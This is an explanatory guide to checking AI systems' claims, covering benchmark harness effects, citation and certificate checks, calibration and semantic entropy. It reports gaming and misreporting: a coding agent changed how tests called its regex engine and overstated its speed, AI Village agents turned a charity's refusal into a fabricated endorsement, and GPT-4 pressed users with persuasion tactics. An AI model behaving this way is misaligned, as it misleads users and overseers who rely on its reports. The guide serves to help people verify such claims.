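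The agent measured its progress on rebar, a large public set of speed tests for such engines. It eventually reported that its engine was 1.4 times as fast as the one written for the Rust programming language, which Luu considers the fastest general-purpose engine. Luu then ran speed tests that had played no part in the agent's work, taken from the file-searching tool ripgrep. On these, the new engine was 10 times slower than Rust's, not counting searches that took too long to finish.

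Luu told the agent that a held-out test would judge its work, and the gap narrowed to 2.4. On the searches that Luu thought most important, the gap was still 4. This is only one trial, but the announcement seems to have worked better than the instruction not to overfit. The details of such a test should stay hidden, because Zhang and colleagues warn that agents could tune their programs to it if they learn which parts they fail.

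The test was unrepresentative, and shortly before publishing, Luu found that the measurement was wrong too, because the agent had changed how the tests called its engine. The table follows the comparison with Rust's engine on rebar.

| The agent's figure | What Luu found |
|---|---|
| 1.4 times as fast | 1.5 times slower with the tests run properly |
| 1.28 times as fast, after a few more hours of work | 1.4 times slower after Luu fixed further shortcuts |
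| 1.5 times as fast, after another night | Luu did not check |

Luu wrote the post quickly and warns that more errors are likely, so the exact ratios don't deserve much trust. The engine can spend several seconds translating a pattern into machine code, after which it outperforms Rust's engine on repeated held-out searches. A chart that left out the translation time would be accurate, but if translation takes 3 seconds and saves 10 milliseconds per search, the user gains only after 300 searches for the same pattern, and most people search for a pattern once.

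### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Two careful tests of the same system can also give different results because they measure different things. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, published two results for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 is a version of the puzzles in which the model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them.

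| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| What carries over from one request to the next | Notes the model has selected | The model's reasoning state, with long conversations condensed |
| Score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Cost of the run | About $26,000 | About $19,000 |

Nothing suggests that either score is fabricated. The model was the same, but the software around it preserved different amounts of its earlier work, and this affected the score more than how much the model reasoned. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

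OpenAI had already argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) that the official setup understated its models' abilities. The two settings keep the model's reasoning and condense long conversations. With both enabled, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official setup. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its argument is reasonable if customers will use the model with those settings.

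The misleading claim compared scores from the two setups. Many reports, including TNW's coverage of the launch, set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still about eight times Sol's score. The Standard score is better for comparing models, and the Provider Adapter score is more useful to someone who will run Astra that way. Either score needs the name of its harness beside it.

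### Costs and withheld code

Repeating a measurement often takes much less money and computing time than producing the result. Lange and colleagues estimate that their newer system spent about $5 on language models and up to two hours on four GPUs for each kernel. Producing 250 kernels would therefore take $1,250 and up to 2,000 hours of GPU time. Someone who already has the kernels only needs to compile and time them. If each takes roughly a minute to compile, most of the work would fit into an afternoon on one GPU. This tests only the finished kernels. Testing a claim that the system produces such kernels reliably would require running the whole system again.

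A random sample reduces the cost further. If a fraction f of the results is false, the chance that a sample of n includes at least one of them is

> 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If one result in ten is false, a sample of 29 has about a 95% chance of including at least one false result. The sample has to be random, because a claimant who picks the examples will pick good ones. The largest speedups are also worth rerunning separately, since a few of them can account for much of an average.

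A person's time may cost more than the computing. Luu found two faults in the engine's tests within minutes, but points out that an agent can produce a claim in seconds that takes a person minutes or hours to understand. Luu has tried giving this work to language models and found their analyses often quite wrong. Because there are now so many speed claims, Luu generally assumes they are misleading unless there is some reason to believe otherwise, and accepts that this will sometimes be unfair. That is a sensible way to save time when a claim affects no decision, but the measurement is worth paying for before a purchase or a release.

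If the claimant won't release the code, a reader can still send new inputs and ask for the outputs. This tests correctness, but the claimant still controls the timing. A trial copy or a remote connection lets the reader measure the timing too, as long as they allow for network delays. If the code is too sensitive to share this way, an independent organisation can run it on a test the claimant has not seen. If the data are confidential, as with medical records, the claimant may be able to run the reader's test program on them and return only the totals.

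A claimant who refuses all of these may have legitimate reasons, such as trade secrets. The figure is then unsupported rather than false, and anyone who quotes it should attribute it to the claimant and give the test conditions. A buyer can write the promised speed into the contract, specify the machine and data for measuring it, and withhold payment until the software reaches that speed.

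## Checking cited sources, endorsements and certificates

An AI-written report may cite a paper, mention a satisfied customer, or state that a certification body has approved the product. The agent's transcript helps verify such a claim only if it contains the outside source's own words, so the reader usually has to read the paper or contact the customer or certification body.

### Four checks for a citation

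As Meiklejohn (2026), in *Science at LLM Speed*, points out, a sound reference, a misapplied one, one with wrong details and an invented one all look much the same on the page. Four checks, in this order, tell them apart:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Are its authors, title, date and other details right?
3. Does its text support the claim?
4. Is it still current?

The first two checks usually take a minute or two with a search engine. The third takes longer because someone has to read the source, and it is easy to skip once the source has passed the first two.

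Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web links that AI systems cite. Deep research agents, which search the web at length and write a report with references, were among the systems they tested. Suppose a report cites this paper, with the right authors, title and year, for the following constructed sentence:

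> Deep research agents make up 18% of the web links they cite.

The citation passes the first two checks and fails the third. The paper's 18.5% figure is the share of links from one agent, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in deep research mode, that did not open. Some of those links had led to real pages that have since disappeared. Only 13.3% of the agent's links showed no sign of ever having existed, compared with 3.5% for OpenAI's, the other deep research agent in the test. A reader who searched the paper for "18" would still find a number that seems to confirm the sentence. The citation also has a problem on the fourth check, because both agents date from 2025 and their makers have released newer models.

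For the first check, it helps to look in the journal volume or conference proceedings where the source should appear. One reference in a scan described below cited volume 14 of a journal that has no volume 14. For the second, the reader should open the link or identifier and compare the title and authors, because a working link can lead to the wrong paper. "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL", another reference in the same scan, had the valid identifier of a different paper by different people. For the fourth, a publisher's page normally shows any correction or retraction, and preprint sites list later versions.

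### Dead links and unsupported claims

Early chatbots often failed the first check. Meiklejohn describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers could not find 55% of the works GPT-3.5 cited and 18% of those GPT-4 cited. Newer systems search the web as they write, so most of their links work.

A link that doesn't open may be invented, or someone may have removed the page. Rao and colleagues used the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, to tell the two apart. They called a dead link stale if the archive held a copy of the page and hallucinated if it held none. Across ten models and agents, 5–18% of links were dead and 3–13% were hallucinated by this definition. Anyone can run the same test by pasting the address into the archive.

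The test can't prove that a link is invented, because the archive never stored some real pages. Rao and colleagues describe their rates of hallucinated links as lower bounds, but counting these pages as invented would make the rates too high. A failed visit by an automated checker is even weaker evidence. Many academic publishers block these checkers, and when the researchers tried blocked addresses in a full browser, 99.7% of them worked.

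Link checkers can help agents as well as readers. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link checker to use on their own answers, the share of dead links fell below 1% for each. GPT-5.1's share fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the checker but kept proposing links that the checker had already flagged.

None of this tests whether a page supports the sentence that cites it. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the consultancy PwC tested this in *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) for 14 models that answered research questions with web search. They checked whether each link opened, then had a language model judge whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. The table shows the results for five of the models.

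| Model | Link opened | Page on topic | Page supported the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

When Onweller and colleagues let the models search more, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and were on topic. They think models mix up facts from different sources when they have more pages to combine. A long list of working references is therefore poor evidence that a report is accurate.

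The figures probably overstate the number of false claims. A claim failed if the page contradicted it or didn't mention it, or if the judge's verdict was uncertain. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including any that may have been the model's own commentary. People reviewed only 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions to calibrate it. The results are best read as the share of cited sentences that a reader could confirm by opening the link.

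### Invented references in conference papers

People can pass on a model's invented references too. Some have reached court filings and consultancy reports, but researchers have counted them most carefully in scientific papers, where the sources are easy to look up. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and found that references to nonexistent sources rose sharply after language models came into wide use. Yin's conservative estimate for 2025 alone is 146,932 such references. The timing suggests that AI caused the rise, but it can't show whether AI produced a given reference, since people invented and garbled references before chatbots existed.

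The best-known cases come from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted in 2025. They work for GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI-written text and false references. They report finding hundreds of suspect citations and list 100 that their staff confirmed, in 53 papers (51 in one place on the page), or 1.1% of those scanned. At least three reviewers had read each paper.

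GPTZero profits from concern about this problem, and the page with the findings also advertises its tool. GPTZero's chief executive says another conference has hired the company to check submissions (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). The list is more convincing than the company's claims about accuracy because it prints every reference in full, so anyone can look them up.

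Shmatko and colleagues distinguish flawed references from hallucinated ones. In their example, citing a famous paper as "Deep leaning" is a flaw, since a person could easily drop a letter, but crediting it to "Samuel LeCun Jackson" is a hallucination. The hallucinated category includes two different faults. One entry names a real paper but leaves out two authors, adds another and gives the wrong conference. A reader could still find that paper and check the claim. Another entry credits an article on virtual avatars to "John Smith and Jane Doe", but no such article exists.

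Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 references by their main fault. Sixty-six were entirely invented, and 27 mixed real and false details. Four attached a real identifier to the wrong reference, two contained unfilled placeholders such as "Firstname Lastname", and one had a plausible title that matched no known work. Ansari did the sorting alone and relied partly on GPTZero's notes, so a second person might have sorted them differently.

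Even a reference that looks wholly invented may stand for a real source. "AutoSciDACT" contained a reference that looked invented, and GPTZero found no match for its title or authors. The paper's authors said a mistake had occurred in generating the reference and supplied the intended one, a real paper with the same first author but a different title. This fits the NeurIPS board's suggestion, quoted by Goldman, that authors may have given a model a partial description of a source and asked it to format the reference. The board added that a false reference doesn't necessarily invalidate the rest of a paper. That is fair, because an experiment doesn't depend on the bibliography, but any claim that relies on the missing source is unsupported.

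The true number of affected papers is probably higher than 53. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) counted only nonexistent works and badly wrong author lists, and estimated that about one in twenty NeurIPS 2025 papers had at least two likely cases. The automated tool used in that study cost about four cents per paper in one large scan. But such tools raise many false alarms. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a checker failed to verify 939 of 5,514 references in surveys of AI research. Of those failures, 78.5% were parsing errors, in which the software had probably misread the text, and 16.4% had broken identifiers. Only 5.1%, or about 48, had no close match anywhere. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, similarly found that most suspicious references were mismatched records or ordinary mistakes, although 30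 were hallucinated.

Because of these false alarms, the conference ICLR added several rounds of human review when it screened its 2026 submissions. ICLR (2025) had warned authors that they were responsible for anything a language model wrote for them. In its account of the process, ICLR (2026) describes these steps:

1. Software extracted the references from each submission and looked for them in several bibliographic databases and on the web.
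2. Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviewing, examined the flagged references.
3. The program chairs, who run the selection of papers, checked all the flagged references again by hand.
4. The conference rejected every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference and gave authors a way to appeal.

At least three people reviewed each flagged paper. Some false alarms occurred because authors had translated a foreign title into English and the databases listed the work under another name.

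ICLR rejected 779 of its 19,525 valid submissions without a full review for breaking its rules. It does not say how many of these rejections were for hallucinated references, but they were at most 4% of submissions. GPTZero had earlier scanned 300 submissions and reported confirmed hallucinated references in 50 of them. At that rate, more than 3,000 of all the submissions would have had at least one. The gap may be partly because some of the 5,042 papers that authors withdrew had hallucinated references, or because the 300 were worse than average.

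The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) found the problem much later, after it had accepted the papers. Its 2026 conference chairs announced in a statement that ACL had rejected more than 100 of them after people confirmed that each cited nonexistent work. An update at the top of the statement adds that the affected papers must go through the normal resubmission process. The fourth check is meant to catch changes like this, which anyone citing an early copy of the statement will miss.

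### What a certificate means

The constructed nanosecond line uses the word "certified", which standards bodies define narrowly. ISO/IEC 17000, the international standard for testing and certification vocabulary, describes certification as a third-party attestation. An organisation that is independent of the supplier and has no interest in the product as a user reviews the evidence, decides whether the product meets stated requirements and, if it does, issues a statement saying so. A supplier's statement about its own product is a declaration, not a certificate, though it may be true and some laws accept it.

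In many fields, any independent organisation can issue certificates, so a buyer needs to judge the issuer. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and DAkkS in Germany, assess whether certification bodies are competent for particular kinds of work. Some laws allow only government-designated bodies to issue certificates. ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone, so a report that a product is "certified by ISO" is wrong as worded.

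If a developer's own agent inspects 12 modules and finds no fault, it hasn't certified them, because the agent is not independent of the developer. At most, the developer could use the agent's findings to support a declaration.

To check a certificate, a reader compares five details with the issuer's public register. Suppose an agent reports that a billing program is "certified secure" and cites a certificate. In this invented example, the certificate is real but doesn't support the claim:

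| Detail | Agent's report | Public register |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Example Certification Ltd | The same, with accreditation for this standard |
| Scope | The billing program | The company's customer support office |
| Standard | ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO/IEC 27001, 2013 edition |
| Number | EC-1047 | EC-1047, in the company's name |
| Validity | Not given | Expired in October 2025 |

The certificate has the wrong scope and has expired, and a newer edition has replaced the standard it cites. Someone who checked only the issuer and the number would have missed these problems and accepted the claim. The standard also can't support the words "certified secure", because ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages information security, not for the security of a program. ISO/IEC 42001 likewise sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, so a company's certificate under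 it does not assess any particular model.

Many certification bodies keep a searchable register on their websites. IAF CertSearch collects management system certificates from many countries, and the Common Criteria portal lists certified security products. The reader should find the register without following a link on the certificate, since a forged certificate can link to a forged register. Some issuers don't publish every certificate, so a missing entry doesn't prove forgery, but the issuer can confirm whether a certificate number is genuine.

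Reports may confuse certification with evidence that agents can easily produce, such as automated checks and passed tests. An automated check shows at most that a program looked for certain faults and found none. A passed test shows that the software behaved correctly in the cases tried. Either can be part of the evidence for a certificate, but no independent party has yet judged whether that evidence is sufficient.

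A formal proof can cover every possible input, which few certification bodies could test, so it may be stronger than a certificate on a narrow question. But it proves only that the code obeys a stated rule, and a person still has to decide whether obeying that rule makes the software safe. The proving software can also be wrong, as Manino and colleagues found in their tests. An inspector issuing a certificate may have examined only a sample and missed a fault, but the certificate identifies who made the decision and which standard they used, so the reader has someone to question.

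### How a refusal became an endorsement

There is no register for checking endorsements from customers or partners, and agents can exaggerate an endorsement as they pass it along. AI Digest documented a case in November 2025 in the AI Village, its long-running project in which agents with their own computers share a group chat. The agents, mostly Claude models of that time, had built the benefits screening tool described earlier and were emailing charities about it. Only Heifer International replied. Two of its representatives wrote separately, one to Claude Opus 4.1 and one to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both said no.

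Opus's first reaction was accurate. Sonnet's written reasoning was that Heifer had "politely declined but engaged with our outreach", which showed that its staff had reviewed the tool. It then told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but also "validated" it, and that this counted as "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that other people approve of something. The claim grew over dozens of emails:

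| Agent | Claim about Heifer in its emails |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | It found the tool valuable, and its Senior Director had tested it |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | It had fully adopted the tool |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | It had highlighted the tool's potential for addiction recovery programmes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | It had "validated" the tool and was "deploying globally" |

Sonnet 4.5 also claimed in an email to another charity that Heifer had tested how quickly the tool loaded, when in fact another agent, o3, had run that test. These messages were among the roughly 300 attempted emails mentioned earlier, some of which publicised a puzzle game.

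The claim spread through the group chat and the agents' notes. A model remembers earlier work only if the text is in its input, so each agent keeps a file of notes that the software adds to every prompt. When an agent shortens an event to a phrase such as "Heifer social proof", the phrase reappears in every later prompt without the email that would contradict it. An agent that learned of the event only through the chat had no reason to doubt it.

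Missing information can't explain Opus's emails. Its notes contained both Sonnet's claim and its own record of the refusal, and it still wrote that Heifer had validated the tool. AI Digest suggests that the model held two contradictory beliefs without noticing, and found no stated intention to deceive in the agents' reasoning. Agents also exaggerated without a mistake to copy. No false endorsement was circulating when they began emailing about the game, but after five to ten emails most of the Claude agents were making things up, such as teachers who used the game in class. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven accurate emails, so the setting didn't make every model exaggerate.

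An agent can come to treat invented data as real in a similar way. When o3 started with empty notes and got stuck creating a Twitter account, it made up a name and password as placeholders. On another occasion, it couldn't find the data it needed and created "synthetic" data instead. Such substitutes are harmless while they are labelled, but agents periodically condense their notes, and if the label is dropped, a later prompt will contain only an ordinary-looking name or number. AI Digest compared the agents and concluded that o3 often treated its own placeholders as real, but did not find the other agents doing this. AI Digest gives no counts, so the size of the difference is unclear.

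People can also carry errors over from their own drafts. This may have happened with one of the invented NeurIPS references, which Ansari found in an early version of what the study calls another paper. Both papers' titles begin with "NFL-BA" and describe the same lighting technique, so they are probably two versions of one paper. Ansari instead suggests that a language model learned the reference from the early version.

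Repetition adds no evidence in any of these cases. Four agents that repeat Heifer's supposed approval count as one source, and the only way to check it is to read Heifer's two emails. Checking is much easier if each note records where a claim came from and quotes the original words. A note that read "Heifer declined, see email" would have been harder to turn into an endorsement than one that read "social proof".

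## What a model's stated confidence is worth

The checks described so far all rely on something outside the model, such as a transcript, a new measurement or a public register. Asking the model how sure it is is much quicker. If its answers were reliable, a reader could accept the confident claims and check only the doubtful ones.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about nine in ten of the statements it makes at 90% confidence should be true. If a reader checks ten such statements and finds that only six are true, the calibration gap is 90 − 60, or 30 percentage points, and the model was overconfident on those statements.

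The Brier score also takes the individual statements into account. A true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0. The reader subtracts this number from the stated confidence, squares the difference, and averages the squares:

> Brier score = (6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 4 × (0.9 − 0)²) / 10 = (0.06 + 3.24) / 10 = 0.33

Zero is a perfect score, and higher is worse. A model that always gave 50%, in effect saying "I don't know", would score 0.25, which is better than these figures. Always giving 60% would have closed the gap between confidence and accuracy and scored 0.24.

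Ten statements are a small sample, but bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If each statement independently had a 90% chance of being true, six or fewer would be true only about 1.3% of the time.

Even when a model is well calibrated, a reader may not be able to tell from its confidence figures which statements to check. If six of ten statements are true and the model gives 60% for each, its average confidence matches its accuracy, but the reader can't tell which four are false. Suppose it instead gives 90% for the six true statements and 70% for the four false ones. The model is then overconfident by 22 points on average, but a reader who starts with the lowest figures finds every error in four checks. Researchers use AUROC to measure how well confidence figures rank true statements above false ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Advani used this score for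 language models judging agents' reports.

### Words, probabilities and agreement

A model's output contains several signals of confidence, and they can conflict.

| Signal | How to obtain it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in words | Ask for a percentage, or look for phrases such as "I'm certain" | The model generates the percentage like any other text |
| Token probabilities | Request them through the developer's programming interface, if it provides them | They depend on the wording as well as the facts |
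| Agreement between answers | Ask the same question several times, starting afresh each time | A repeated error looks the same as a repeated truth |

In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) review earlier research that found larger models' internal probabilities reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. They point out that this calibration alone doesn't help users, who see only the text. A model might give "Toronto" a probability of 40% and still write "The capital is Toronto" without hedging.

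Confident wording can also make readers worse at checking claims. In experiments that Müller and colleagues cite, a language model's help made people better at verifying claims, except when the model was convincingly wrong. In those cases, people did worse than they did without its help.

Token probabilities can be hard to interpret because a model may divide its probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris", which makes each one look uncertain. Measuring how often a model's sampled answers agree avoids this problem if the answers are compared by meaning rather than wording.

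### How semantic entropy works

Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's answers vary in meaning. The standard reference is Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, which builds on a 2023 paper by three of the same researchers. The method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with its settings allowing the answer to vary.
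2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. Another language model usually makes this judgment.
3. Calculate the spread across the groups.

In the simplest version, the spread is

> SE = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k and ln is the natural logarithm. The sum runs over all the groups.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives an example in which a model answers "What is the capital of Canada?" with "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto". To make five answers, add an invented one, "It's Toronto". All five wordings are different, but there are only three meanings. Toronto has three of the five answers, and Montreal and Vancouver have one each:

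> SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.95

The table compares this result with other ways the five answers could have turned out.

| Five answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Toronto five times | 0 |
| Toronto four times, Montreal once | 0.50 |
| Toronto three times, Montreal and Vancouver once each | 0.95 |
| Five different cities | 1.61 |

The capital is Ottawa, so even the majority answer is wrong. A high score shows only that the model's answer is unstable, not which answer is right.

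Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using ten answers per question. Its average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a measure that used only the probabilities of the wording. They also adapted the method to longer texts, which is closer to what someone checking a report needs. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people, from which the researchers extracted 150 factual claims. Software turned each claim into questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. If the new answers disagreed with the claim or with each other, the claim was suspect.

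Grouping answers by meaning sometimes goes wrong. One model gave the launch of a British television service as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others. The software treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

### Errors that a model repeats

The first row of the table shows the method's main weakness. A model that answers "Toronto" five times has a semantic entropy of zero, the same as one that answers "Ottawa" five times. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, so it would have caught the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai. They state that it doesn't address errors a model has learned consistently, so it can't catch a common misconception the model learned from its training text.

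*Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, when all of a model's sampled answers agreed, they were wrong nearly half the time. *HACK* (2025) found more high-certainty errors in Mistral models after halving the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. A tester who lowers the temperature can therefore get more agreement without any gain in accuracy.

The method has further problems with newer models. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) at the bank BNY tested four models on questions a bank might ask and some general ones. When a model hallucinated, all its sampled answers fell into a single group in 39% to 99% of cases, depending on the question set. The table shows AUROC for GPT-5.4 and omits a set of only 30 questions.

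| Questions | Semantic entropy | Graded similarity | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law knowledge | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Ambiguous general questions | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Invented financial summaries | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Questions needing several steps | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Questions about a short passage | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Amounts on handwritten cheques | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

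On four of the six sets, standard semantic entropy did little better than chance, partly because of how Pawar and colleagues grouped the answers. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and grouped answers with similar enough lists, rather than checking whether one answer implied another. Two answers that differ by one digit can easily end up in the same group. The method in the "graded similarity" column uses the same lists but measures how similar the answers are without grouping them. It did much better on the financial summaries and the cheques, so the answers there did vary, and the grouping had hidden it. On finance and law knowledge, it was still close to chance.

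The last column measures how much the model's probability for its own wording varied from answer to answer. This measure was more useful than semantic entropy on most sets, but it also fails when a model repeats an error with steady confidence. Among wrong answers that fell into one group, 21% to 56% had lower token uncertainty than the typical correct answer. GPT-5.4's interface returned a probability only for the token the model chose, so the researchers couldn't see how close the alternatives were in probability.

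Disagreement among a model's answers can also be a false alarm, because the answers may all be correct. One question asked how many people sit on a criminal jury, and the accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the country or state.

Pawar and colleagues found that no method was best in every case. A classifier that combined agreement with token probabilities led or tied in 11 of 26 comparisons, but it needs answers to questions like the user's that someone has already marked right or wrong. An organisation that checks thousands of similar answers could produce these examples, but someone with a single report probably couldn't.

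### Wrong answers instead of "I don't know"

A model could also show its uncertainty by declining to answer, although ordinary scoring gives it little reason to. The AA-Omniscience test measures how often models do this. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The company that runs the test, Artificial Analysis, defines the hallucination rate as

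> wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, out of all those it didn't get right. That definition confirms the earlier reading of GPT-5.5's scores. The net score adds points for right answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and ignores abstentions, so a model with equal numbers of right and wrong answers scores 0.

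Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, lists these leaders:

| Measure | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% |
| Lowest hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 |

The most accurate model, Fable 5.1, is far from the most cautious. Its net score is 46. If that is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, which fits the published description, it answered 22% of the questions wrongly, or about two-thirds of the 32% it didn't get right. Argon's net score was not among the top three, so by the same formula it answered at most about 48% correctly. It avoided errors largely by leaving questions unanswered or only partly answered.

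Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, Fable 5.1 would earn 68 − 66, or 2 points per hundred questions. A model with Argon's 4% hallucination rate would beat that by getting just 15% of the questions right. But a low hallucination rate alone doesn't show that a model knows much. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the previous version of the test.

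Models have improved quickly on this test. At its launch in November 2025, the best net score was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44. Scores from version 1.1 aren't comparable with these, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

The test measures recall of published facts, not whether an agent accurately reports its own work. A model that declines to guess a court ruling may still falsely claim to have read 240 files.

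### Predicting success before and after a task

A model can estimate its chance of success before it starts a task or after it finishes. Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with one method of each kind, but they used short questions rather than long tasks.

One method predicted, from a question, whether the model would answer correctly. Earlier research had trained a language model to do this, but Farquhar and colleagues used a simpler version, which trained a small classifier on the model's internal state. Its AUROC was 0.69, and it did worse when the questions differed from those in its training. The other method, called P(True), showed the model several of its own answers and asked whether the main one was true. The probability the model gave to "true" served as its confidence. P(True) scored 0.70, even with up to 20 marked examples in the prompt, so seeing the finished answers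 brought little advantage over the earlier prediction. Both methods scored well below semantic entropy's 0.79.

A model may contain the information that a prediction needs without expressing it in the text. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 study that found signs of this. Models' internal states indicated that a question had no answer, even when the models invented one.

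Users can measure an agent's predictions on their own tasks. They ask for a probability of success before each task and again afterwards, then check the outcome themselves. In this invented example, an agent attempts 20 tasks and completes 12:

| When the agent gave its estimate | Stated chance of success | Tasks completed | Gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before each task | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 0.28 |
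| After each task | 95% | 60% | 35 points | 0.36 |

Here the attempts raised the agent's stated confidence but made its estimates worse. The false claims of complete coverage that Smyth and colleagues found are a reason to watch for this pattern. A user who found that the agent's estimates were too high could lower future ones accordingly, but would have to measure again after changing the model or the type of task.

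### Asking for a second opinion

The simplest self-check is to ask the model whether its claim is true. Farquhar and colleagues found that this worked less well than semantic entropy on the GPT-4 biographies. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so self-checks may be better in today's models than in those they tested. A self-check can also catch an arithmetic error or a sentence that contradicts the previous one, because the evidence for those errors is in the text.

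A second model helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of false claims will get past both. If they always make the same mistakes, 10% will, and the second model adds nothing. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so the true figure is probably in between.

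In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) prove that for any collection of models that a program could list, there is a set of correct answers on which every model makes at least one error. They add that the same theorem applies to a model acting as a checker. This rules out a perfect checker, but one that finds most errors would still be useful, and the proof does not establish how many errors a checker can find.

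How well a second model can check a report depends heavily on what it is given. Advani's judges had only the conversation and did poorly, whereas OverclaimBench's judge had a list of the files the agent had touched. A model that sees only the report can judge only whether the account is plausible, and fabricated accounts are usually plausible.

### What happens when a user objects

Many users challenge an answer they doubt. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a study by researchers from Harvard, MIT and the University of Warwick, examined how a model replied to such challenges. According to Walsh's MIT Sloan article *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the replies.

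When the consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically defended it with more statistics and analysis. If they persisted, it added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort but kept its original conclusion. After further objections, it used a wider mix of appeals to logic, credibility and rapport. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts the number of consultants at 244. That figure and Walsh's 72 may refer to different groups, since Walsh describes the 72 as those who tried to validate GPT-4's output.

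The findings about GPT-4 circulated widely in early 2026, but the model dates from 2023. Downes (2026) makes the same criticism and also doubts that the task has a single correct answer. The second point matters because a model should defend a sound recommendation against a mistaken objection. The study is better evidence about the style of GPT-4's replies than about how often GPT-4 defended errors, and it can't show how current models behave.

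Models can also give in too easily. Müller and colleagues cite research in which five AI assistants systematically told users what they wanted to hear. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes the familiar reply in which a chatbot agrees that it was wrong and then makes another error. A model's defence or retraction of a claim is therefore weak evidence of whether the claim is true, as with the Gemini agent's confession about its simulated scans.

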